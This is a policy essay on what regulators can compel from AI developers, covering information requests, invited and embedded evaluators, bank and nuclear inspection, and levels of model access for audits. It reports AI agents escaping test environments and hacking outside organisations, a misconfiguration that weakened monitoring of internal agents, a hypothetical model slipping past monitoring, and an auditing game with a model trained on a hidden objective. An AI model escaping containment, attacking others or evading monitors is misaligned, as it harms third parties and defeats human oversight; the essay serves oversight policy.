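# What AI regulators should be able to compel from developers, judged by the record of past document demands

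## How regulators obtain information from AI developers

Compelled production means handing over documents, data or access because the law requires it, on pain of a penalty or a court order. Governments use it routinely. Drug makers must let inspectors into their factories, tax authorities can demand a firm's financial records, and antitrust officials can obtain commercial information by subpoena (a legal order to produce documents or testify), as *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out. It is newer for AI developers. The European Union's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. The office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's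 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

In October, the Commission sent requests for information to two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had broken out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for hosting models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing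 the replies and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. It is unclear whether the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers a model that escapes from a test, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted.

### What a regulator might ask for

The kinds of records a developer holds differ in how much they reveal and how much harm a leak would do. The hypothetical examples below are records that an investigator of a breach like the one at Hugging Face could reasonably look for.

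| Material | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained AI model; whoever holds them can run and alter it | The files needed to run the escaped model again and see whether it repeats the attack |
| Source code | The programs that engineers wrote to train, test and run the model | The program that should have kept the agent off the internet |
| Training data | The text, images and practice tasks from which the model learned | Exercises that rewarded the model for breaking into computers |
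| Internal evaluations | The developer's own tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, published or not | Scores from a test of hacking skill that staff ran before the breach |
| Agent logs | The record of an agent's instructions, writing and actions during a task | The commands the agent issued that day, in order |
| User conversations | What customers typed and what the model replied | A chat in which the same model helped a customer probe a stranger's server |
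| Staff messages | Emails, chats and minutes of meetings | An engineer's warning to a manager about a hole in the test environment |
| Security records | Logs of traffic and access on the company's computers, and reports on known weaknesses | A network log with the time of each outside connection |

Most of the information regulators want exists only inside the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) distinguishes the developer's information about how it built a model from information about what happens when people use it. Any record of the second kind is with the organisations that deploy the model, but often nobody collects it. A demand to the developer alone will therefore miss some of what a regulator wants, and some of it may not exist until someone is required to record it.

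### Four routes

The easiest way for a regulator to get information is for the company to volunteer it. Voluntary sharing includes published safety documents, private briefings, and access for outside evaluators whom the developer invites to work on its premises. Companies share out of goodwill or to avoid something worse, and they choose what anyone sees. Until August 2026, the AI Office could engage with developers only informally, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). In the hacking cases, the AI Office sent its requests after judging the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report recounted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Ofcom, Britain's communications and online safety regulator, does not base decisions on volunteered material even when it looks adequate.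 It generally uses its legal powers afterwards to confirm that the material is accurate and complete, according to its *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025).

A standing duty to report requires a company to give the regulator certain information on a schedule or after certain events, without being asked. Lawmakers choose the subjects in advance, and the company writes the report. A 2023 US presidential order, described in LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, directed the Commerce Department to collect such reports from developers of the most powerful models. The reports were to cover the models' training, who held the weights and how they guarded them, and the results of red-teaming (staged attacks meant to expose a model's flaws). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

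Two state laws signed later that year, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also rely on reporting. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that both require large developers to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and to send confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models. These summaries are hard to verify because neither law requires the underlying evaluation data or gives officials an independent way to check the company's account. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society organisations made a similar complaint about Europe, that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves.

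When a regulator compels production on demand, it chooses the question, but the company still searches its own files and decides which of them answer it. The regulator needs a legal power, a penalty that the company takes seriously, and enough knowledge to ask. In the EU, the instrument is the information request under Article 91 of the AI Act. In the United States, it is often the civil investigative demand, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for competition and consumer protection, describes as "a kind of subpoena" that a court can enforce. Such a demand can require written answers as well as existing documents (FTC, 2025). Ofcom can go further and require a recipient to generate information it does not yet have, or to produce documents held outside the United Kingdom.

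In an inspection, the regulator's own staff enter premises or systems and choose what to examine. This requires a right of entry and inspectors who understand what they see. Kwon and Casper note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear facilities with real-time access to monitoring data. EU authorities that police AI products can make unannounced visits, take samples to reverse-engineer and, under certain conditions, read source code, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Inspecting a model may not involve a visit. Ofcom, for instance, can require a company to let an authorised person watch a test remotely as it runs.

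Bank supervisors use several of these routes at once. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes the same for developers of the most capable models. Developers would report regularly, and supervisors would request more information where something raised concern. Supervisors would also sit in on internal meetings and interview employees at all levels. Supervisors who attend meetings learn what information there is to request. Wills concedes that supervisors may become too deferential to the industry, and that the secrets they gather would make them a target for hackers.

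As of December 2026, the European Commission has the broadest powers written for AI developers. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate models with access to their source code, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. In the United States, the FTC can use its general investigative powers on most companies, and California and New York have enacted reporting duties. A Senate bill introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights. In the United Kingdom, Ofcom can demand information from anyone who appears to hold it, including AI developers, but only for its online safety work.

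### The information gap

A regulator has to describe the documents it wants without having seen them, while the company knows what exists. If the AI Office asks for every report on a model's hacking ability, it may miss the decisive numbers because they are in a spreadsheet that nobody at the company calls a report. If it asks for everything related to security, the company is likely to object to the burden or deliver more than the office can read.

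Regulators cannot easily check a company's claim that the material they want does not exist. Ofcom has written that when a company says this informally, it may use its powers to get formal confirmation or to make the company generate the information. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, questioned the second option because it read the passage as letting Ofcom order a provider to create something the provider had said it neither had nor could create. A company cannot hand over what it is unable to make, but a regulator that accepted every such answer would have no way to catch a false one. *An Economy of AI Agents* observes that banks tend to game the stress tests their regulators set, and that AI firms might have considerable leeway to manipulate what they share.

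When a product is on sale, a regulator can also learn about it from customer complaints, researchers' experiments, journalists and competitors. None of these sources is available for a model that the developer uses only inside the company. Such a model can also carry more risk than the public version. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change company code or start training runs.

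Their central argument is that the usual order of enforcement does not work for internal models. A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under the law, then compels disclosure, then judges what it receives. With an internal model, the regulator cannot yet compel the facts that would bring the company under the law, such as how much computing power went into training, what the model can do and what staff use it for. The Senate bill, for example, would require developers to hand over weights, code and data "on request", but officials can send a request only to a company they already know to be covered. Because the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's hands, a company could break the duty for years without anyone noticing.

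Existing laws give regulators some information about AI developers, but less about the models they run internally. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies them but doesn't show what they run internally. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a detailed report when a provider places a model on the market. For a model kept in-house, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. The remaining source is employees, who now have channels for raising concerns under California's law and at the AI Office.

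Kwon and Casper read the statutes as they stood in January 2026, before the AI Office had enforced anything. Uuk reports that the office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about internal testing, including how many incidents there were and how the companies have changed their safety practices. So the gap does not stop a regulator from asking. But the office asked after the companies had disclosed the breaches, and each breach had a victim outside the company who could have spoken up. If the agents had done their damage within the developers' own networks, the office might not have known to ask.

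### The life of a demand

A demand for information usually follows similar steps. The regulator decides to make the demand, drafts it and serves it. The two sides negotiate, and the company may contest the demand. The company then produces the material, and the regulator checks it and penalises failures to comply.

Before requesting information, Ofcom weighs the purpose of the request against the burden on the recipient and considers whether the information is available elsewhere. It usually sends the company a draft so that the company can point out unclear wording or an impossible deadline. It may skip the draft in an investigation, where advance notice could give someone time to destroy documents. Ofcom normally serves (formally delivers) the notice by email.

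In the United States, the FTC then requires the company to meet its staff and raise any problems with the demand. The staff may agree in writing to narrow the request or extend the deadline. A company that still objects can petition the FTC's commissioners to limit or quash the demand. If it loses and refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to order compliance, and the company can be punished for contempt only if it defies that order. A different FTC instrument, the order for a special report, carries a penalty for each day of default after a thirty-day grace period.

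Courts have mostly backed the FTC. In a post listing cases from 2016 to 2018, the agency counted 12 court actions against recipients that had not fully complied with its demands. All 11 that had ended did so with a court enforcing the demand or a settlement after the company complied. The FTC chose which cases to bring, however, and the count does not measure how complete the documents were. Regulators have to check that separately. At Ofcom, a central team called the Information Registry tracks each response for completeness, accuracy and timeliness, and can refer failures to enforcement staff.

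### When a demand has worked

A demand has worked if the regulator got the material, got it in time to use it, and found it complete and true, without undue harm to legitimate interests. The first three conditions match what regulators already ask for. Ofcom's *How to comply with the Online Safety Act* calls for "clear, complete and accurate responses" by the deadline, and an incomplete answer, like a late one, can count as a failure to comply. Whether material arrives in time depends on the harm. Five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the Commission had received replies but had not opened a formal investigation, and developers may well have replaced the models concerned by then.

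Besides taking up a company's time and incurring legal fees, a demand for information can expose trade secrets to competitors, intrude on the privacy of users' conversations, and infringe the company's right to confidential advice from its lawyers. Protecting these interests can conflict with getting complete, true and prompt information. For example, a full copy of a model's weights on a government server would be complete, true and available at once, but anyone who stole it could run the model.

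## Invited evaluators and examiners with legal powers

One way to protect a developer's secrets is to have an outsider examine them on the developer's premises, so no copy leaves. If companies invited capable outsiders in and let them report honestly, regulators might have little need to compel anything. Several AI developers tried such arrangements in 2026. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have worked inside companies for decades, but they have a legal right to be there.

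### The investigation at OpenAI

The most thoroughly documented invited investigation followed the Hugging Face breach. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let three researchers study how its agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They started that evening and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which also sets out the terms on which they worked.

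The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes, and whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI chose the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, although it had described related events that began in May and others that continued after 13 July. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI had been careless would have wanted answers to most of the excluded questions.

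The original plan was for two days on site. The researchers first worked from about 285 agent transcripts that OpenAI's staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked how the staff had made the selection and noted in their drafts what seemed to be missing. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and on the last visit supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. Allowing for overlap, the researchers then had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had written them and estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity.

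Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), too much for three people to read. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was among those involved in the incident. This used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast they could process text from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Wijk and colleagues still describe the agents as often unreliable and their work as hard to check. A regulator that compelled OpenAI to hand over the same files would need a similar budget just to find out what they contained about this one incident.

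The visiting researchers could not query the main model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The visiting researchers also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could ask for more data, and several times they received it. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unedited, and they saw no evidence to the contrary, although parts of the agents' own logs were unreliable.

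OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, so the authors paraphrased others. They stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the authors changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

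In a footnote, the researchers explain that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that they knew a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting anyone in after the next incident. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their findings. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it also shows that an evaluator can hold back without any company asking, because it needs to be invited to investigate again.

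Even so, the public had a detailed independent account within about six weeks of the incident. In early December, the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's replies about the same events. The Commission gained its powers too late to have investigated first, but nothing in its procedure suggests it would have matched that pace.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with the developer's agreement and access like an employee's. METR first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw this exposed, in which changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify traffic from internal agents and made it much less likely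 that anyone would monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

A demand for documents would probably have missed that flaw, because an internal memo is unlikely to describe a weakness that nobody has noticed. The evaluator found it by working with the live system. That system is hard to reproduce for testing outside the company because developers constantly change their models, tools and permissions.

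At first the public learned little from the pilot. METR (2026) gave its 26-page report to Anthropic and a redacted version to some of its own staff. In May it published more detailed findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That report came from a wider exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In October, METR described a second three-week attack on a monitoring system, this time at OpenAI and with a Redwood employee. The testers again found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

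The larger commitments came in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would give a team of evaluators continuing access, and compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar commitment soon afterwards. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR staff had started work. The six staff had company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

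In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions.

METR's first major assessment under this closer access appeared on 5 November and examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the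 earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

The access also let METR check the risk report that Anthropic had published in August, by reading the private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to endorse Anthropic's report would have had little reason to publish that doubt.

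OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

### The dispute over publication

In private, companies and evaluators had argued about who would control the results. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies then sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The parties discussed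 having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

Stan (2026), summarising the Reuters story in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, wrote that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

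Some of this caution is reasonable, because an evaluator who sits among a developer's engineers will overhear things that have nothing to do with safety. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the secrets a company most wants to protect can also be the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. If so, even a redaction made in good faith can remove the evidence for a finding.

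METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see how much was missing, but had to trust METR's reading of it.

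On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full version of the assessment. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that the reasons against publishing the material did not justify refusing to show it privately to a parliamentary committee.

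Byrne's argument is a good answer to Anthropic's stated reason, because rivals cannot use a document they never see. Anthropic could reply that a committee of politicians is more likely to leak than a team of specialists, though White did not make that point in his letter to Byrne. Byrne still had to persuade the company. Commons committees have a formal power to send for papers, but no dependable modern way to punish an outsider who refuses, and Byrne threatened no penalty in the letter requesting the document.

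Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would settle many of these disputes in advance. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a company that refused a request would have to explain why. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The company could redact only narrowly defined categories of sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to a government body if nobody else had dealt with them.

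These terms would improve on most agreements so far, but they would apply only if a developer accepted them. The same authors warn that a voluntary system may expose well-intentioned companies to legal and reputational risk while shielding those that stay out. They suggest that contracts could reassure developers by letting them withdraw before an evaluator publishes. However, a company could use that right to block a report that the public needed to read.

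The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, could test models only with their developers' cooperation, because it had no legal power to insist. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The government told Parliament on 3 December that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". That answer, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), did not name the models, so it does not rule out that some went untested.

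*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes from such facts that embedding METR is not a real check, because Anthropic can revoke its authority at will. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR has acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. But METR refuses payment and has published doubts about Anthropic's risk threshold, which is evidence against the charge that it cannot be critical. The objection about revocation is harder to answer, because Anthropic would keep that power however well METR behaved.

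### Examiners with a right of entry

National banks in the United States must accept examiners. Under section 481 of title 12 of the US Code, the Comptroller of the Currency appoints examiners, who visit every national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. They may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps teams of examiners permanently at the largest banks. A bank can show its examiner a legally privileged document and still assert the privilege against others.

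Nuclear plants have resident inspectors under a Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulation, 10 C.F.R. 50.70. On request, a plant must provide rent-free office space where inspectors can work without being watched or overheard. It must give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to ordinary checks for identity, security and radiation safety. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. AI companies have promised evaluators the same "employee-like" access, but one idea in the October talks was for company staff to watch the evaluators work.

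| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Examiners at US national banks | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Agreement with the company | Statute | Regulation that binds the plant's operator |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions and a fixed period | All the affairs of the bank | Records, premises and activities related to the licence |
| Further visits | When OpenAI invited them | As often as the Comptroller thinks necessary | Continuous presence |
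| What the public sees | A report that OpenAI could redact | Usually nothing, because examination reports are confidential | Inspection reports, without sensitive security details |

In the last row, the invited researchers do better than the bank examiners. A bank examiner may learn far more than METR did, but will normally report only to the agency and the bank. If outsiders are to judge a developer's claims, the law must provide for publishing some of what examiners find, as well as giving examiners a right of access.

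Inspectors can have legal access without loosening security. Charnock and colleagues note that inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room and have read-only access to a bank's systems. The United Nations' nuclear inspectors keep to agreed points within a site, and the host state's representatives can accompany them. A law on AI inspections could adopt similar precautions, which would also reduce the amount of secret material on evaluators' own computers. Attackers do target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that thieves had stolen a key to public models from it and that intruders had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

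### When legal access was not enough

JPMorgan Chase had dozens of OCC examiners on its premises in 2012, when traders in its Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the bank stopped sending the OCC its investment bank's daily profit-and-loss reports early in 2012. According to the OCC, chief executive Jamie Dimon had ordered the halt and thought the agency did not need the figures. The bank resumed the reports after the OCC objected.

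The investment bank was a separate division, so this interruption did not itself hide the losing trades. But it shows that a company under permanent supervision, with examiners on site, may still decide for itself how much its regulator needs to know. The OCC could insist because it had legal authority. An embedded evaluator without that authority could have left or, if its contract allowed, complained publicly.

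More damagingly, the bank left the losing portfolio's results out of routine reports from the Chief Investment Office. OCC examiners had the power to request any information they needed, but for some months they did not ask for what was missing. The Senate investigators blamed the OCC as well as the bank, because examiners had not followed up on the missing information or on repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits.

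Lack of information was a smaller part of the problem at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank failed in March 2023, the day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve, which has statutory powers of examination, supervised it. In a review published that April, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, reported that when the bank failed it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices of weaknesses it had yet to fix. That was about three times the number at comparable banks.

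Supervisors saw weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in three successive yearly examinations, but issued a formal finding only in November 2022. The bank failed before they could complete a planned downgrade of its rating. They also spent more than seven months preparing an agreement to make the bank fix its risk management, but never delivered it. Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had underestimated how vulnerable the bank was and had not pushed hard enough on the problems they identified. He attributed part of the delay to a shift in the Fed's policy and culture that left staff feeling they needed more evidence before acting.

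An AI regulator could easily repeat this failure. Suppose an inspector at a developer learns that a model has twice got past its monitoring during tests. If the inspector's agency needs six months to agree on a letter, the company may have trained and deployed two successors by then. Faster access would make little difference unless someone at the agency had the authority to act on incomplete evidence.

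### Supervision and regulatory capture

Peter Wills's proposal for AI developers draws on this banking model, in which officials have broad powers to gather information and discretion in how they respond. The case for it is that good rules are hard to write for a technology that changes quickly. A rule that requires a certain test may be out of date by the time it takes effect, while a supervisor on the premises can notice a new risk and ask about it the same week. Supervision also suits AI because much of the danger lies in models that outsiders never see.

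The main objection is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because supervisors who spend years inside a company depend on its staff for information, come to share their view of what is normal, and may hope to work there one day. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study why its supervisors had not acted on the risks that led to the financial crisis. Staff told Beim that supervisors deferred to the banks, and one said that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. Capture is more likely in frontier AI than in banking, because frontier AI has few companies and few experts outside them, and the companies pay far more than governments do.

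Wills treats capture as a risk to manage and still favours supervision. Governments have some tools for managing that risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one site. An agency can also send a second team to check the first one's work. These measures help most with personal loyalty and job offers, and less with dependence on the company's own explanations. Reducing that dependence requires staff skilled enough to test the explanations.

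A stronger reply is that invited evaluators face the same pressures with fewer defences. METR's researchers said that concern for future invitations had influenced their choices. A bank examiner may also want to stay on good terms with the bank, but keeps the right to enter if they fall out. The objection would be more convincing if the alternative to supervision were an evaluator with no ties to the industry, but so far the companies have chosen most of their own evaluators.

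### What an invitation can and cannot secure

Invited evaluators have been better than written demands at finding things nobody had written down. They can change their questions from day to day, and staff who have agreed to help will explain what a file means. A company's lawyers have little reason to do that when answering a formal request. At OpenAI, the researchers learned how the company had selected the first transcripts by asking the people who knew. A formal request with the wrong search terms might have returned the same partial set, and the regulator might have thought it was complete. Developers can also choose evaluators with skills that few public bodies have, and let them start within hours.

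Legal powers let a regulator examine companies that have something to lose by cooperating, including developers that would never invite an evaluator. The regulator can ask whether the safeguards were adequate even when the company would rather discuss only what the model did, and the company cannot end the inquiry when the findings turn bad. The company can also face penalties for a false answer, whereas an invited evaluator who suspects one can usually only note it.

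The evidence from AI companies covers less than a year and comes from developers that wanted to be seen to cooperate. It doesn't show how a less willing company would behave, or how the same developers would behave during a lawsuit or just before selling shares to the public. The banking cases are older and better documented, but they are failures that investigators chose to study, so they are little help in estimating how often examiners prevented a loss.

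A government could let evaluators continue by agreement and keep a legal power for when a company refuses, narrows or withdraws access. Regulators may then also demand the evaluators' own work. After a data breach at the US bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the company to hand over its security consultant's report, a precedent that Charnock and colleagues cite as a risk for developers. The AI Office could similarly request the unredacted METR assessment from Anthropic under Article 91 of the AI Act if it needed the document to judge whether the company was complying with the Act, and could fine the company for refusing.

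## Access to the model: queries, weights and source code

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach could read what OpenAI's agents had written, but they could not query the main model. Logs record how a model behaved on one occasion. Finding out what it would do in other circumstances requires running it or examining its internals, and auditors generally want more access for this than companies want to give.

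### From outputs to infrastructure

Researchers usually sort access by how much of the model an outsider can see. Black-box access lets the outsider send inputs and read outputs, white-box access lets them examine the model's internal workings, and grey-box access covers whatever lies between. These labels are too vague for a legal demand. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, as a form of white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data under grey-box access. A regulator can avoid this ambiguity by naming the operations it wants to perform.

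Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model would help someone break into a hospital's computers. The simplest test is to ask it in many different ways and read the outputs. This shows how the model responds to the requests testers thought of, but it cannot rule out that another wording would succeed, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Testers who use the public product also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate safety filter. Charnock and colleagues therefore count it as black-box access when a developer switches off the filters or supplies a version of the model that never learned to refuse. A dishonest tester could use such a version to plan a real attack.

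A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one. A regulator who can see these probabilities can tell how close the model came to an answer it did not give. If the model would begin a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who tried 100 times would miss this about 99 percent of the time, while a regulator could see it directly in the probabilities. An outsider who collects enough of these probabilities can also work out details of the model's size and architecture.

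Between input and output, a model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to detect patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany behavior such as lying. A regulator could use a probe to check whether the model had classified the hospital request as a test, even if nothing in the reply suggested it. But activations also carry information about the weights, and Casper and colleagues warn that certain combinations of activations and weights could let an outsider reconstruct the model.

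Fine-tuning shows what the model could do if somebody removed its safeguards. Training a model to refuse can hide a dangerous ability without removing it, and Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid such training. This test matters most if customers can fine-tune the model or thieves might steal it. It also creates a risk, because the tester ends up with a model that helps attackers and a method for making another.

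With the weights, a regulator could run all these tests without the developer's help. It could also calculate which small changes to an input would make a harmful answer more likely, which often finds weaknesses faster than guessing. But if the weights were stolen, the company would have no way to recall them.

Source code shows how the company trained, filtered and tested the model. It might reveal that the company's servers treat evaluators' accounts differently from customers'. It also saves auditors time, because they don't have to repeat the search for settings that make fine-tuning work, which may have taken the developers weeks. But auditors who read the code also see methods that competitors would like to have.

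The hosting infrastructure is the computers and software on which the model runs. A regulator can inspect it to check that the model it tested is the one that staff and customers use, and that the monitoring is switched on. METR found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring through this kind of access. The inspector also learns how the company protects its systems, and may see users' conversations.

### The argument over black-box audits

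Casper and colleagues argued against relying on outputs in January 2024, when outside auditors of the leading models had mostly received black-box access. They argued that queries can prove that a model has a failure but not that it has none. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

An auditor might want to test a model for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With black-box access, the auditor could ask political questions as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the replies, but different questions might have given a different result. With white-box access, the auditor could test whether the model's activations differ at all depending on the user's politics. If no classifier could use the activations to tell conservative users from liberal ones, that would be much stronger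 evidence that the model does not pander to them.

In 2021, while lobbying over the draft AI Act, Google said that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defend this kind of testing, known as black-box testing, more carefully, because it works on any kind of model, shows how the system behaves in practice and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. They treat it as the minimum for an informative audit and leave open when an auditor needs more.

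A 2025 experiment offers limited evidence that auditors do better with more than query access. Researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this auditing game as a direct test of access. However, only one team was limited to queries, and because the other three had both the weights and the training data, the result cannot show whether they needed the weights or could have succeeded with the training data alone.

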